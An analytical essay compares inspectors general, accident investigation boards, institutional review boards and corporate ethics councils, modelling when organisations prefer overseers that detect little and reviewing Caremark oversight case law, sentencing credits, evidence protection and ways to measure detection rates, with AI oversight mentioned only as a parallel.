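# What makes an oversight body find problems: inspectors general, accident boards, ethics review and AI oversight compared

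## Four kinds of oversight body

An oversight body is a person or group whose job is to examine the conduct of an organisation it does not run. Government departments, airlines, hospitals and technology companies all deal with such bodies in some form. Of two oversight bodies with nearly the same name and mandate, one can uncover fraud or a fatal design fault while the other works for years without recording a serious problem. The second body may have had little to find, or it may have missed serious problems or never been in a position to see them.

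Talent and courage help an oversight body find problems, but its success may also depend in good part on structure: who hires the overseers, who can dismiss them, who pays, what they can demand to see, and whether anyone outside reads what they write. Four kinds of oversight body differ enough on these points to make a comparison useful. In the United States, federal law sets the terms for inspectors general, accident investigation boards and institutional review boards, while companies set the terms for their own ethics councils. Companies that build advanced AI, and legislators who want to supervise them, now face the same design choices.

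### Inspectors general

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports both to its head and to the legislature. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Wilhelm, 2022) traces the American version to an "Inspector General and Comptroller" that Congress created for the State Department in 1959. The modern form dates from 1976, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in its audit and investigation units. A House committee proposed putting those units under a single official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress adopted that model, used a similar one for the Department of Energy in 1977, and extended it with the Inspector General Act of 1978, which initially covered 12 IGs. By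 March 2022 there were 74 statutory IGs.

In 33 departments and larger agencies, the President appoints the inspector general (IG) and the Senate confirms the appointment. In 31 smaller entities, mostly commissions, boards and government-sponsored enterprises, the head of the entity appoints the IG, so the IG owes the job to the person who runs what the IG examines. Another ten IGs have their own statutes.

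Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General*, the President must choose Senate-confirmed IGs for integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigation, without regard to party. These IGs work under the general supervision of the agency head, who may not stop them from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce documents or testify. Wilhelm notes that some agencies have exceptions for national security. The President can remove an IG, but must send both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days beforehand.

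IGs mostly review current or past conduct. Congress can require a review by statute, the President or members of Congress can request one, and an IG can also start one on its own initiative. Wilhelm distinguishes three main types of review. A performance audit often covers a whole programme. An inspection or evaluation tends to be narrower, sometimes covering a single facility. An investigation concerns alleged misconduct by a particular employee, contractor or grantee. The IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine how long veterans wait for medical care. It audited several facilities in a regional network, inspected one medical facility, and investigated staff accused of manipulating the waiting-time figures.

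An IG cannot give orders to the agency. *U.S. Inspectors General*, Johnson and Newcomer's book-length study of these offices, points out that agencies have no legal obligation to accept an IG's recommendations, though they must give feedback on them. For audits, *Title 5* of the U.S. Code gives the agency head six months to decide what to do about each finding and recommendation. An IG cannot prosecute either. When investigators collect evidence of a crime, the Department of Justice decides whether to bring a case.

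### Accident investigation boards

An accident investigation board is a public body that establishes the causes of accidents and recommends changes, without regulating or punishing anyone. Congress created the American example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, then separated it from the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that the two were separated because an accident inquiry may call into question the department's own rules and supervision, and the public would have reason to doubt an investigator who belonged to that department.

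Five members lead the board. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization*, the President appoints them with the Senate's consent for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have technical expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering. The President may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The agency is small, with about 420 staff in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*.

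The board's investigations start with an accident. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires it to investigate every accident involving civil aircraft, major marine casualties, pipeline accidents that kill someone or do substantial damage, and most railway accidents that are equally serious. It chooses which road accidents to investigate, and it can investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring pattern.

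After a crash, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the recordings and its internal documents about the accident. An NTSB investigator-in-charge runs the field work and usually brings in the airline, the manufacturer and others as "parties", which lend technical staff. The board depends on these staff because they are often the only people who know the aircraft well. The parties help gather facts and may submit their own analyses, but the board bases its conclusions on the work of its own staff. Other government agencies can also take part in the inquiry, but not in deciding the cause.

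An accident board publishes a report on the facts, normally with one or more "probable causes", and a set of safety recommendations. It does not assign fault. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an NTSB investigation is a fact-finding proceeding with no adverse parties, and its purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. If the Attorney General, in consultation with the board's chairman, concludes that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead.

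The NTSB writes no safety rules and cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary 90 days to accept or refuse it in writing, with reasons for any refusal. Title 49 also requires the board to publish the recommendation and the reply.

### Institutional review boards

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Congress established these committees in law with the National Research Act of 1974, two years after newspapers revealed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had for decades left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe how the disease progressed. Two sets of federal rules followed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rules cover research that the department funds or conducts, and the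 rules of the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, cover studies of those products. In 1981 the two agencies adopted identical provisions on membership, review, criteria for approval and suspension.

An IRB has at least five members of varying backgrounds. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to review proposals at a meeting where most members are present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, except in an expedited procedure. The members read the study plan and the information the researchers intend to give their subjects. They can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and approval takes a majority of those present. They then notify the researchers and the institution in writing.

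Of the four kinds of oversight body, only the IRB holds a veto by law. University or hospital officials may turn down a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not go ahead with one it has refused. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, an IRB can also withdraw approval from research already under way if it departs from the IRB's requirements or has led to unexpected serious harm.

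An IRB has more power to block research than to investigate it. It has no subpoena power and no staff of investigators. It may send someone to observe a study, but most of what it knows comes from the researchers' own applications and reports. It often belongs to the institution whose research it reviews, and federal rules do not require it to publish its decisions.

### Corporate ethics councils

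An ethics council is a group that a company appoints to advise it on the ethics of its products. Google and Axon, a maker of police equipment, each announced one in the late 2010s. No statute requires a company to have a council or specifies who should sit on it. The council's authority comes from a charter that the company writes and can change, or sometimes from little more than an announcement and the members' terms of appointment.

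Company AI councils vary in when they review products and what they produce. A council may see a product while engineers can still change it, or hear of it only after launch. It may give private advice, publish a report or write a list of principles. Unless its charter provides for it, the council cannot demand documents, delay a product or insist on an answer. Whatever the charter says, members can exert influence by resigning and explaining why in public, as far as any confidentiality agreement allows. A company could voluntarily bind itself more tightly, for instance by contract.

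### Approval in advance and investigation afterwards

IRBs and accident boards face almost opposite tasks. An accident board starts with wreckage, so it already knows that something went wrong and has evidence to examine, even if that evidence is damaged. The hard part is explaining the accident.

An IRB reviews research plans before the studies begin. Most of the plans may be harmless, and the dangerous flaw in the rare bad one may lie in something the researchers left out. It is also hard to tell when a review has prevented harm. If the members insist on a lower dose, nobody will learn whether the original dose would have injured anyone. A flaw the board misses comes to light only if a subject is harmed and somebody connects the harm to the plan.

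An IG looks for conduct that has already occurred and left records. Unlike an accident board, it has no crash site to start from, so it has to decide where in a large department to look. An ethics council can be in any of these positions, depending on what the company brings to it and when.

For this reason, raw counts of findings are nearly useless for comparing one family with another. A finding is a recorded conclusion that a specific problem exists or caused harm. The IG offices together issued 3,828 audit and evaluation reports in fiscal year 2017, according to figures from the IGs' own council cited by Johnson and Newcomer. The NTSB issued more than 14,300 safety recommendations between 1967 and 2016, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Neither number shows how many problems there were to find.

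Suppose that an accident board investigates 20 crashes and correctly establishes the cause of 16, while an IRB reads 500 research plans, of which 5 contain a dangerous flaw, and catches 4 of them. The accident board has four times as many findings, but both bodies have a detection rate (the share of existing problems that a body finds) of 80 per cent. In practice, the IRB would not know that 5 plans were flawed. The accident board would know how many crashes it investigated, but that total leaves out hazards that have not yet caused a crash.

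### Five features to compare

If counts cannot settle which kind of body works best, it makes more sense to ask what each is built to do. Five features of structure could plausibly affect whether an oversight body finds problems in the overseen organisation, that is, the agency, company, laboratory or research team whose conduct it examines:

- Appointment and removal: who picks the overseers, and on what grounds someone can dismiss them.
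- Power to abolish: who can close the body altogether.
- Money and selection: who pays for the review, and whether the overseen organisation chooses its own reviewer.
- Access and compulsion: what the body may see, and what it can do when someone refuses.
- Publication and answer: whether outsiders can read the findings, and whether anyone must respond to them.

All five can differ widely between the written rules and actual practice. Formal independence is what a law or charter grants, and practical independence is what the overseers have when somebody powerful objects to them. For example, the NTSB's statute lists the grounds for removing a member, but in March 2026 the White House dismissed one member, Todd Inman. AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed* (2026) reported that he said he had received no reason. On paper, the four families compare as follows.

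| | Inspector general (Senate-confirmed) | NTSB | IRB | Ethics council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | President appoints, Senate confirms; President may remove, with reasons to Congress 30 days before | President appoints, Senate confirms; five-year terms; removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Institution usually appoints; federal rules give members no protection against removal | Company appoints and removes |
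| Power to abolish | Congress | Congress | Institution, which then needs another IRB for research under the federal rules | Company |
| Money and selection | Congress funds; the budget request goes through the agency head; agency cannot pick another IG | Congress funds; airlines and manufacturers cannot pick another investigator | Institution usually pays, and chooses which IRB to use | Company pays and chooses |
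| Access and compulsion | Agency records by right; subpoena for documents held outside the federal government | Right to enter accident sites, copy records and question witnesses; subpoena | Researchers' plans and reports; may observe the research; no subpoena | Whatever the company agrees to share |
| Publication and answer | Reports to Congress and online; agency head decides on audit recommendations within six months | Reports free online; Secretary of Transportation answers within 90 days | Written decision to researchers and institution; no duty to publish; research cannot start without approval | Whatever the charter provides |

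## What liability cover is, and how it differs from protecting evidence

Liability cover is oversight whose main effect is to reduce the overseen organisation's legal or reputational exposure, whether or not it finds any problems. A company that writes the charter for its own ethics council can design the council to find problems, or mainly to let the company show that somebody was watching.

The definition leaves out motives because outsiders can rarely prove why a company set up a committee, and the motive may not determine the result. A chief executive who wants criticism may appoint busy friends who never see an internal document. Another may want only a press release but happen to appoint a stubborn chair who uncovers a serious defect.

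An effective oversight body also reduces an organisation's legal exposure, because it catches defects before they hurt anyone who could sue. One way to distinguish this from liability cover is to ask whether the organisation would be just as protected if the body had examined nothing. It would be if a judge would credit a safety committee simply for meeting four times a year, but not if the protection depends on engineers repairing defects that the committee finds.

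### Why an organisation might want an overseer that finds little

There is a simple argument for expecting organisations to drift towards liability cover:

1. An organisation gains from having an overseer, because judges, regulators and customers treat it more favourably.
2. It loses when the overseer records a serious problem, because anyone who later sues or prosecutes can use the record to prove that the organisation knew.
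3. It controls the overseer's design.
4. It will therefore tend to favour an overseer's existence over its ability to detect problems.

Premise 3 holds for ethics councils but not for inspectors general or the NTSB, whose terms Congress sets. IRBs fall in between, and critics have accused them of protecting institutions more than research subjects.

Weak committee designs can spread without anyone planning it, even if every founder was sincere. This will happen if companies keep the committees that cause no trouble and close the ones that do, and other companies copy the ones that remain.

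A small model shows when the argument works. Suppose that a product has one serious defect and the overseer finds it with probability *p*. The body is then worth

*B* + *p*(*S* − *K*)

to the organisation. *B* is the benefit of having the body at all. *S* is the harm averted that the organisation would have borne itself, after paying for repairs. *K* is the exposure that a record of the defect creates. The organisation collects *B* whatever happens, and *S* − *K* only if the overseer finds the defect.

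With *B* set at $3 million, the body has these values to the organisation, in millions of dollars:

| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 4, *K* = 10 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| *S* = 10, *K* = 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

When *S* is 4 and *K* is 10, a discovery costs the organisation $6 million, so its ideal overseer never finds anything. If *S* is 10 and *K* is 4, the organisation gains $6 million from a discovery and wants the overseer most likely to find the defect. *B* doesn't affect which *p* is best, but it does affect whether the organisation wants an overseer at all. In the first case, it would accept one with less than an even chance of finding the defect.

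*S* includes only the harm that the organisation itself would have suffered. Suppose a defect would cause $40 million of injuries, and the victims would recover $4 million from the company. Finding the defect would spare the public $40 million of harm but leave a company with a *K* of 10 worse off.

The model also assumes that *B* stays the same however good the overseer is, which is realistic only if outsiders cannot tell a good overseer from a bad one. Suppose that prosecutors and customers could observe *p* and gave credit in proportion, so that *B* = 12*p*. With *S* at 4 and *K* at 10, the total becomes 12*p* − 6*p*, or 6*p*. This rises with *p*, so the company that wanted a blind overseer now wants a good one. The argument therefore depends on how much credit a company gets merely for having an overseer and how much a record of a problem costs it, and American law offers evidence on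 both.

### The duty of directors to oversee

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware courts define their directors' duties. If directors fail in those duties, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. Since 1996 these suits have included claims that directors failed in their oversight, known as Caremark claims after the company in the first case.

Caremark was a health-care company with consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom prescribed its products. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of Medicare or Medicaid patients. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million to the government and private insurers. The judge, Allen (1996), held in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for informing them whether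 it is obeying the law. An earlier Delaware ruling, from 1963, had found that directors had no duty to install a system for detecting wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Allen read that ruling narrowly, partly because new federal sentencing rules rewarded companies for compliance programmes.

Caremark already had an ethics committee on its board, an internal audit plan and an outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, which in February 1993 reported no material weaknesses in the company's controls. A later indictment alleged that Caremark had by then been paying a Minneapolis doctor since 1986 to distribute a growth hormone, and that the payments eventually exceeded $1.1 million. The investigation that led to the charges came from outside the company. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services opened it in August 1991, and investigators subpoenaed the contracts. In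 February 1995 Price Waterhouse told the audit and ethics committee that it was not aware of any illegal acts connected with that investigation. Four months later the board approved a settlement that included a guilty plea.

Allen nevertheless saw very little chance that a court would find the directors at fault. He had some reason to think so, because the law on such contracts was unclear and lawyers had advised the board that the contracts were legal. But he also counted the company's compliance structures in the directors' favour, although they had not prevented the losses. The shareholders' suit ended in a settlement that brought the company no money but required a new compliance committee of four directors, which would meet at least four times a year. Allen remarked that the board already had a working committee for this purpose, and he did not think the changes very significant.

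The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Under that standard, directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. For years, few plaintiffs could show either failure.

One exception was the suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. Three people died in 2015 after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through the company's plants. According to the complaint, managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten more in 2014. The board's minutes for 2014 did not mention these tests, but did note a report that a recent sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. In their defence, the directors pointed to government inspections, safety manuals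 and outside audits. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) replied that these showed what managers had done but revealed no effort by the board, and he let the suit proceed.

The best support for premise 1 is Strine's explanation of why other suits fail. He wrote that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that the board had some system, such as a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. The court was "not examining the effectiveness" of such a system after the fact. One dismissed case he cited was against the directors of General Motors, whose customers had died. The company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the plaintiffs complained that it should have had a better one.

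A board that only pretends to oversee the company, in bad faith, can still lose in principle. But shareholders have to prove the bad faith, which is much harder when a committee has kept regular minutes. The protection shields directors from claims that they owe the company money, but it doesn't protect the company when a customer sues. Even for directors, the gain may be modest. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) reports that insurers have often paid to settle the claims in other oversight cases.

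### What a record of problems costs

Two cases against Boeing's directors give conflicting evidence on premise 2. The first followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019. Before suing, shareholders used their right to inspect company records to obtain more than 44,000 documents. None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee discussed the first crash in parts of five-minute slots, and treated it as a matter of supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues.

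Zurn (2021), the judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed the oversight claim to go ahead and took the directors' own emails as evidence that they knew what they should have been doing. Days after the second crash, one director had proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. He later recalled that meetings at another company where he had served began with product safety and only then turned to money. This fits premise 2, since the plaintiffs would have had less to quote from a director who had written nothing.

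But gaps in the record hurt the directors as well, so a board that keeps problems out of its records may strengthen the case against itself. Zurn relied on agendas and minutes that did not mention safety, and she thought it reasonable to infer that if information that would have helped the directors was missing from the documents, it did not exist. Strine had drawn a similar conclusion from Blue Bell's minutes.

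The second Boeing suit concerned a door plug, a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. By then, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), Boeing's board had overhauled its oversight and created an aerospace safety committee. This time the records contained many safety reports, and shareholders argued that the many warnings about manufacturing were red flags that the directors had ignored. In August 2026 Zurn dismissed all the claims. According to Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, she refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Reports about problems that managers were already investigating and fixing could instead show that the system was working. Their firm represented Boeing and the directors, so they had an interest in reading the ruling broadly. But Yim, Cohen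 and colleagues (2026), at another firm, also thought that it seemed to reduce directors' exposure to liability, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

Other recent cases have had mixed results. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) lists several suits that survived in the two years after the Blue Bell ruling and several that were dismissed since 2023, although judges have let claims proceed where plaintiffs described ignored warnings in detail. In September 2025, for example, a judge allowed most of a claim that former directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, had failed to set up oversight of its compliance with FDA rules (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). The first Caremark claim to reach trial, against Blue Bell's directors,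 finished its hearings only in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable.

*K* therefore seems to be small for directors who respond to what they learn, and a good record may even protect them. The company may face a larger *K*. In many American states a jury can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that knew of a danger and disregarded it, and a dated internal report is among the best evidence of what the company knew. The people who commission an oversight body can therefore have different interests from the people who would pay damages because of its findings. The model leaves out this difference because it treats the organisation as a single decision-maker.

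### Credit for compliance programmes

Federal sentencing rules explicitly reward organisations for having an internal system of oversight. Since 1991, a judge who fines an organisation for a federal crime has started from a base amount, usually the largest of the offender's gain, the victims' loss and a figure from a table. The judge then multiplies it by a range that depends on a "culpability score". The score starts at 5, rises for aggravating facts and falls for mitigating ones. An effective compliance and ethics programme lowers the score by three points.

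The multiplier runs from 1.0 to 2.0 at a score of 5, and from 0.4 to 0.8 at a score of 2. For an organisation with a base amount of $10 million, the credit would cut the fine by 60 per cent, from between $10 million and $20 million to between $4 million and $8 million.

The rules are meant to exclude empty programmes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Remedying Harm from Criminal Conduct, and Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2005) requires the organisation to exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and to promote an ethical culture. A programme can still qualify if it missed the crime for which the organisation is being punished, but the organisation loses the credit if it learned of the crime and unreasonably delayed telling the authorities.

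On paper this is a large benefit, but judges hardly ever grant it. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) uses Sentencing Commission data to show that, of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021, 11 received the credit. Nearly 90 per cent of the offenders had no compliance programme. Some of the rest had one, but very few of them persuaded a judge that it was effective. The chance of a reduced fine has therefore been a poor reason for a company to set up a compliance programme.

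That is a good objection to premise 1 as it applies to sentencing. It is weaker against the premise as a whole, because the data cover only convicted organisations. Since 1999 federal prosecutors have also weighed compliance programmes when deciding whether to charge a company. If a prosecutor deferred or dropped a case because of a company's programme, that company may never appear in the Commission's figures. A company whose programme prevented the crime would not appear either. The first explanation supports liability cover and the second contradicts it, but the figures cannot be used to tell them apart. About 70 per cent of the offenders also had fewer than 50 employees, so the data describe small firms better than the corporations that can afford elaborate programmes.

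The 11 successes are odd because none of these organisations had reported its crime to the authorities. In seven of the cases the court also raised the score because people in authority had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. Grilli and colleagues could not say how the programmes had met the standard, because the court files did not describe them fully. Judges gave credit for oversight that, at a minimum, had not led the organisation to report itself, though a programme that fails once may still work well in general.

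The same rules give a larger reward, a five-point reduction, to an organisation that reports its crime before an investigation begins, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. This can lower its score from 5 to 0, which reduces the multiplier to between 0.05 and 0.20 and the fine in the example to between $500,000 and $2 million. In the model, this discount reduces *K*, because a company that finds a crime and promptly reports it pays less for having found it. Only 1.5 per cent of organisations sentenced under the fine rules received the discount, though again, others that came forward may have avoided prosecution.

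The rules also make deliberate ignorance risky. Managers who arrange never to hear bad news may avoid a paper trail, but a larger organisation's score still rises if a senior person took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. Courts applied the increase for involvement in or tolerance of crime to 58 per cent of the organisations sentenced under the fine rules.

Prosecutors have tried to tie the benefit more closely to performance. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, updated in 2019 and 2020, they should ask whether a company's programme is well designed, applied in good faith and effective in practice. These questions are meant to make *B* depend on *p*, but their success depends on how well a prosecutor can judge a programme that the company itself describes.

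### Symbolic and cosmetic compliance

Sociologists and lawyers doubted such judgements well before the guidance appeared. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and four co-authors studied a random sample of 1,024 federal decisions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, without asking whether these worked. Judges did this more often when the plaintiffs had little power. Edelman called the structures symbolic and argued that employers and their advisers first decide what compliance looks like, and judges gradually accept their version as the legal standard.

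The study is some of the best evidence for premise 1, because it covers many ordinary cases, whereas the Delaware rulings cover a few famous ones. But it concerns one field of law and ends in 1999. It also measures how closely judges examined the structures, not how good the structures were. A judge could defer to a grievance procedure without checking it and be right by luck.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct. She argued that many may be largely window dressing, which wins a company legitimacy in the market and lighter treatment in court. Rules that reward such programmes also benefit the lawyers and consultants who sell them. In her view, society loses both the money companies spend on structures that do not work and some of the law's deterrent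 effect.

Later studies found that some programmes do change conduct. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tracked the make-up of management at 708 private American employers from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training had little effect on the share of managers who were women or Black. Employers that made particular people responsible for results, through affirmative action plans, committees or dedicated staff, saw the broadest gains. An outsider glancing at an employer's policies might give a training course as much credit as a committee with a target to meet.

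Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found something similar in environmental law. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency has had a policy of encouraging companies to find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) reported that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Firms that volunteer may differ from the rest in ways that no comparison can fully account for. An earlier paper by the same researchers found that companies were more likely to keep such commitments when regulators were watching them closely.

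Krawiec's claim is therefore too strong if it means that internal oversight never works. The studies fit the model better than they fit either extreme. Programmes did more where somebody had to produce results, and companies kept their promises more often where an outsider was likely to notice a breach.

### Protecting evidence

Accident investigation boards also limit liability, so a critic might ask why they do not count as liability cover. Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Airlines and manufacturers benefit, because a jury that heard an official finding of cause might rely on it alone.

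The board's own regulations apply the bar only to the report that contains the board's conclusions and probable cause. A court may admit the investigators' factual reports, and investigators can testify about the facts they found but can't give an opinion on the cause. The victims' lawyers therefore can't rely on the board's conclusion in court, but they can use nearly all the evidence behind it. They can examine the same wreckage, question the same mechanics and hire their own experts.

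International rules take the same approach. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements for other purposes, unless a competent authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. These rules exist because investigators need pilots and engineers to describe their own mistakes, and people will say less if they expect their words to be used in a prosecution.

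Confidential reporting extends the idea to mistakes that have not yet caused an accident. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report hazards and errors. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation, subject to conditions such as a clean recent record. This does protect the person who made the mistake, but in return NASA receives an account that the pilot would probably not have given otherwise.

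In the model, evidence protection lowers *K* and leaves the overseer free to raise *p*, whereas liability cover keeps *p* low so that *K* never arises. Both spare an organisation some exposure, so they can look similar. But evidence protection is useful only when investigators have found something worth protecting. Liability cover works best when the files contain nothing for them to find.

No rule reduces *K* to zero. In 2007 the Congressional Research Service described concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Companies would have little reason to do this if the bar on using reports in court removed all the danger, and a published finding can still damage a company's sales and its position in settlement talks. Zurn's 2021 opinion on Boeing recounts earlier NTSB criticism of the company's battery testing and pilot manuals as part of the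 shareholders' account of its safety record. Pilots' unions opposed the board's proposal for video recorders in cockpits, partly because they feared misuse of the recordings despite the legal protections.

Attorney-client privilege works very differently. A company that suspects wrongdoing can ask its lawyers to investigate. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell those lawyers. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied it to an inquiry by Kellogg Brown & Root, a military contractor, into alleged fraud. Federal contracting rules required the company to have a programme for such inquiries, but the court held that the privilege applied as long as legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the inquiry.

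Privilege covers communications with lawyers but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. A plaintiff can question the same employees and demand ordinary business records. But it is hard for the plaintiff to know whom to question and which records to demand, which the internal inquiry has already worked out. The company also decides whether to waive the privilege, so it can publish an inquiry that clears it and withhold a damaging one, although publishing part of an inquiry may oblige it to hand over more.

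Privilege may also encourage detection, because without it companies might ask their lawyers fewer questions and learn less about their own misconduct. But it leaves the public much worse off than the rules for NTSB reports do. Anyone can read an NTSB report, and only its use in court is restricted, whereas a privileged report can be kept secret from the court, the regulator and the next victim. An internal inquiry may find the problem and lead managers to fix it, but if they choose to do nothing, nobody outside the company will know that they were aware of the problem.

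### Whether no-blame inquiries let wrongdoers escape

Bereaved families often object to investigations that refuse to assign fault. If a mechanic signed for work that nobody did, or an executive overruled an engineer to save money, an account of "causes" can seem evasive. The protected evidence may also be the best available, and a witness statement that explains the crash is little comfort to a family that cannot use it in court.

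Defenders reply that the investigation is only one of several proceedings. Annex 13 calls for accident inquiries to be kept separate from judicial ones, but does not forbid the judicial ones. After the 737 MAX crashes, as Zurn noted, investigations and lawsuits went ahead before many regulators and courts. Prosecutors can also act, as they did after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people aboard. The NTSB traced the fire to oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had prepared for shipping without proper safety caps. Federal prosecutors brought their own case, and in 1999 a jury convicted the company on several counts.

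The reply is sound, but the other proceedings may achieve little. An appeals court overturned all of SabreTech's convictions except one, for failing to train its staff. Prosecutors accused Mark Forkner, a former Boeing pilot, of deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX. He was the only individual to stand trial over the aircraft, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A no-blame rule did not cause either result, since the prosecutors had their own powers to gather evidence. But where no prosecutor or plaintiff has such powers, a rule that keeps investigators' evidence out of court could come close to granting immunity.

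## How to tell whether a body uncovers problems

Prosecutors, customers and legislators can reward good oversight only if they can tell it from bad. They would need to know the detection rate, which extends the *p* of the earlier model from one defect to many. Leaving aside false alarms,

findings = existing problems × detection rate

and outsiders usually see only the findings, so a short list can reflect good conduct or poor detection. Researchers who compare police oversight agencies by the share of complaints they uphold face the same ambiguity.

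### Savings, returns and accepted recommendations

American inspectors general advertise their value in dollars. For fiscal year 2025, the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, the IGs' own council, put their potential savings at $65.6 billion. Their budgets came to about $3.9 billion, so the council claimed a return of about $17 per dollar. Of the savings, $45 billion came from audit recommendations, split almost evenly between spending that auditors questioned and money they thought agencies could put to better use. The other $20.6 billion came from investigations, as fines, restitution, settlements and similar sums from court cases, plus voluntary repayments.

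The savings are "potential" because the audit figure counts what auditors recommended, whether or not the agency agreed or recovered anything. The figure also varies widely. Recommendations to put money to better use came to $16.5 billion in 2020, $74.6 billion in 2023 and $22.9 billion in 2025. Pandemic spending probably gave auditors more to question for a while, but their skill at finding waste is unlikely to have changed that much. Output measures can also move in opposite directions. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of reports fell by almost half, to 1,999, while the potential savings rose by about a fifth.

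In *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness*, a Brookings Institution study, Hudak and Wallack (2016) used a stricter measure. They divided what each IG office brought in from audits and investigations in a year by the office's budget. Where they could, they counted only money that the agency recovered or avoided spending. Otherwise they used the amount that managers had agreed to or, in rare cases, the auditors' original figure. The average return for 2004 to 2014 ranged from $39.80 per dollar at the Social Security Administration to 80 cents at the Department of Homeland Security.

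The 50-fold difference in returns could reflect the agencies' work, the quality of their IG offices, or both. Social Security pays out benefits, so many of its errors have an obvious dollar value, whereas a lapse in guarding the President has none. But the Homeland Security office did have serious problems. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2014 that its former acting head had jeopardised its independence, in part by editing or delaying reports to suit department officials. An agency that tightens its own controls would also lower its IG's return, because there would be less money to recover.

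Accident boards prefer to count how often recipients carry out their recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed. That figure excludes recommendations that are still open, and an average doesn't show which recipients are slower. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that the board had marked nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA over 25 years as closed after unacceptable action, or as superseded by a new recommendation after a later crash.

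The acceptance rate for a board's recommendations measures how others respond to the board, not how much the board detects. A board that missed the real cause of every accident but recommended cheap, sensible improvements could score close to 100 per cent. If it started to find design faults that were expensive to fix and manufacturers were reluctant to act, its score would fall.

### Planted cases

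A tester can estimate an overseer's detection rate directly by planting known problems in its workload and counting how many it catches. If a review board catches 15 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate for flaws of that kind is about 75 per cent. If it also found 12 real flaws of similar difficulty over the same period, about 16 existed and it missed about 4.

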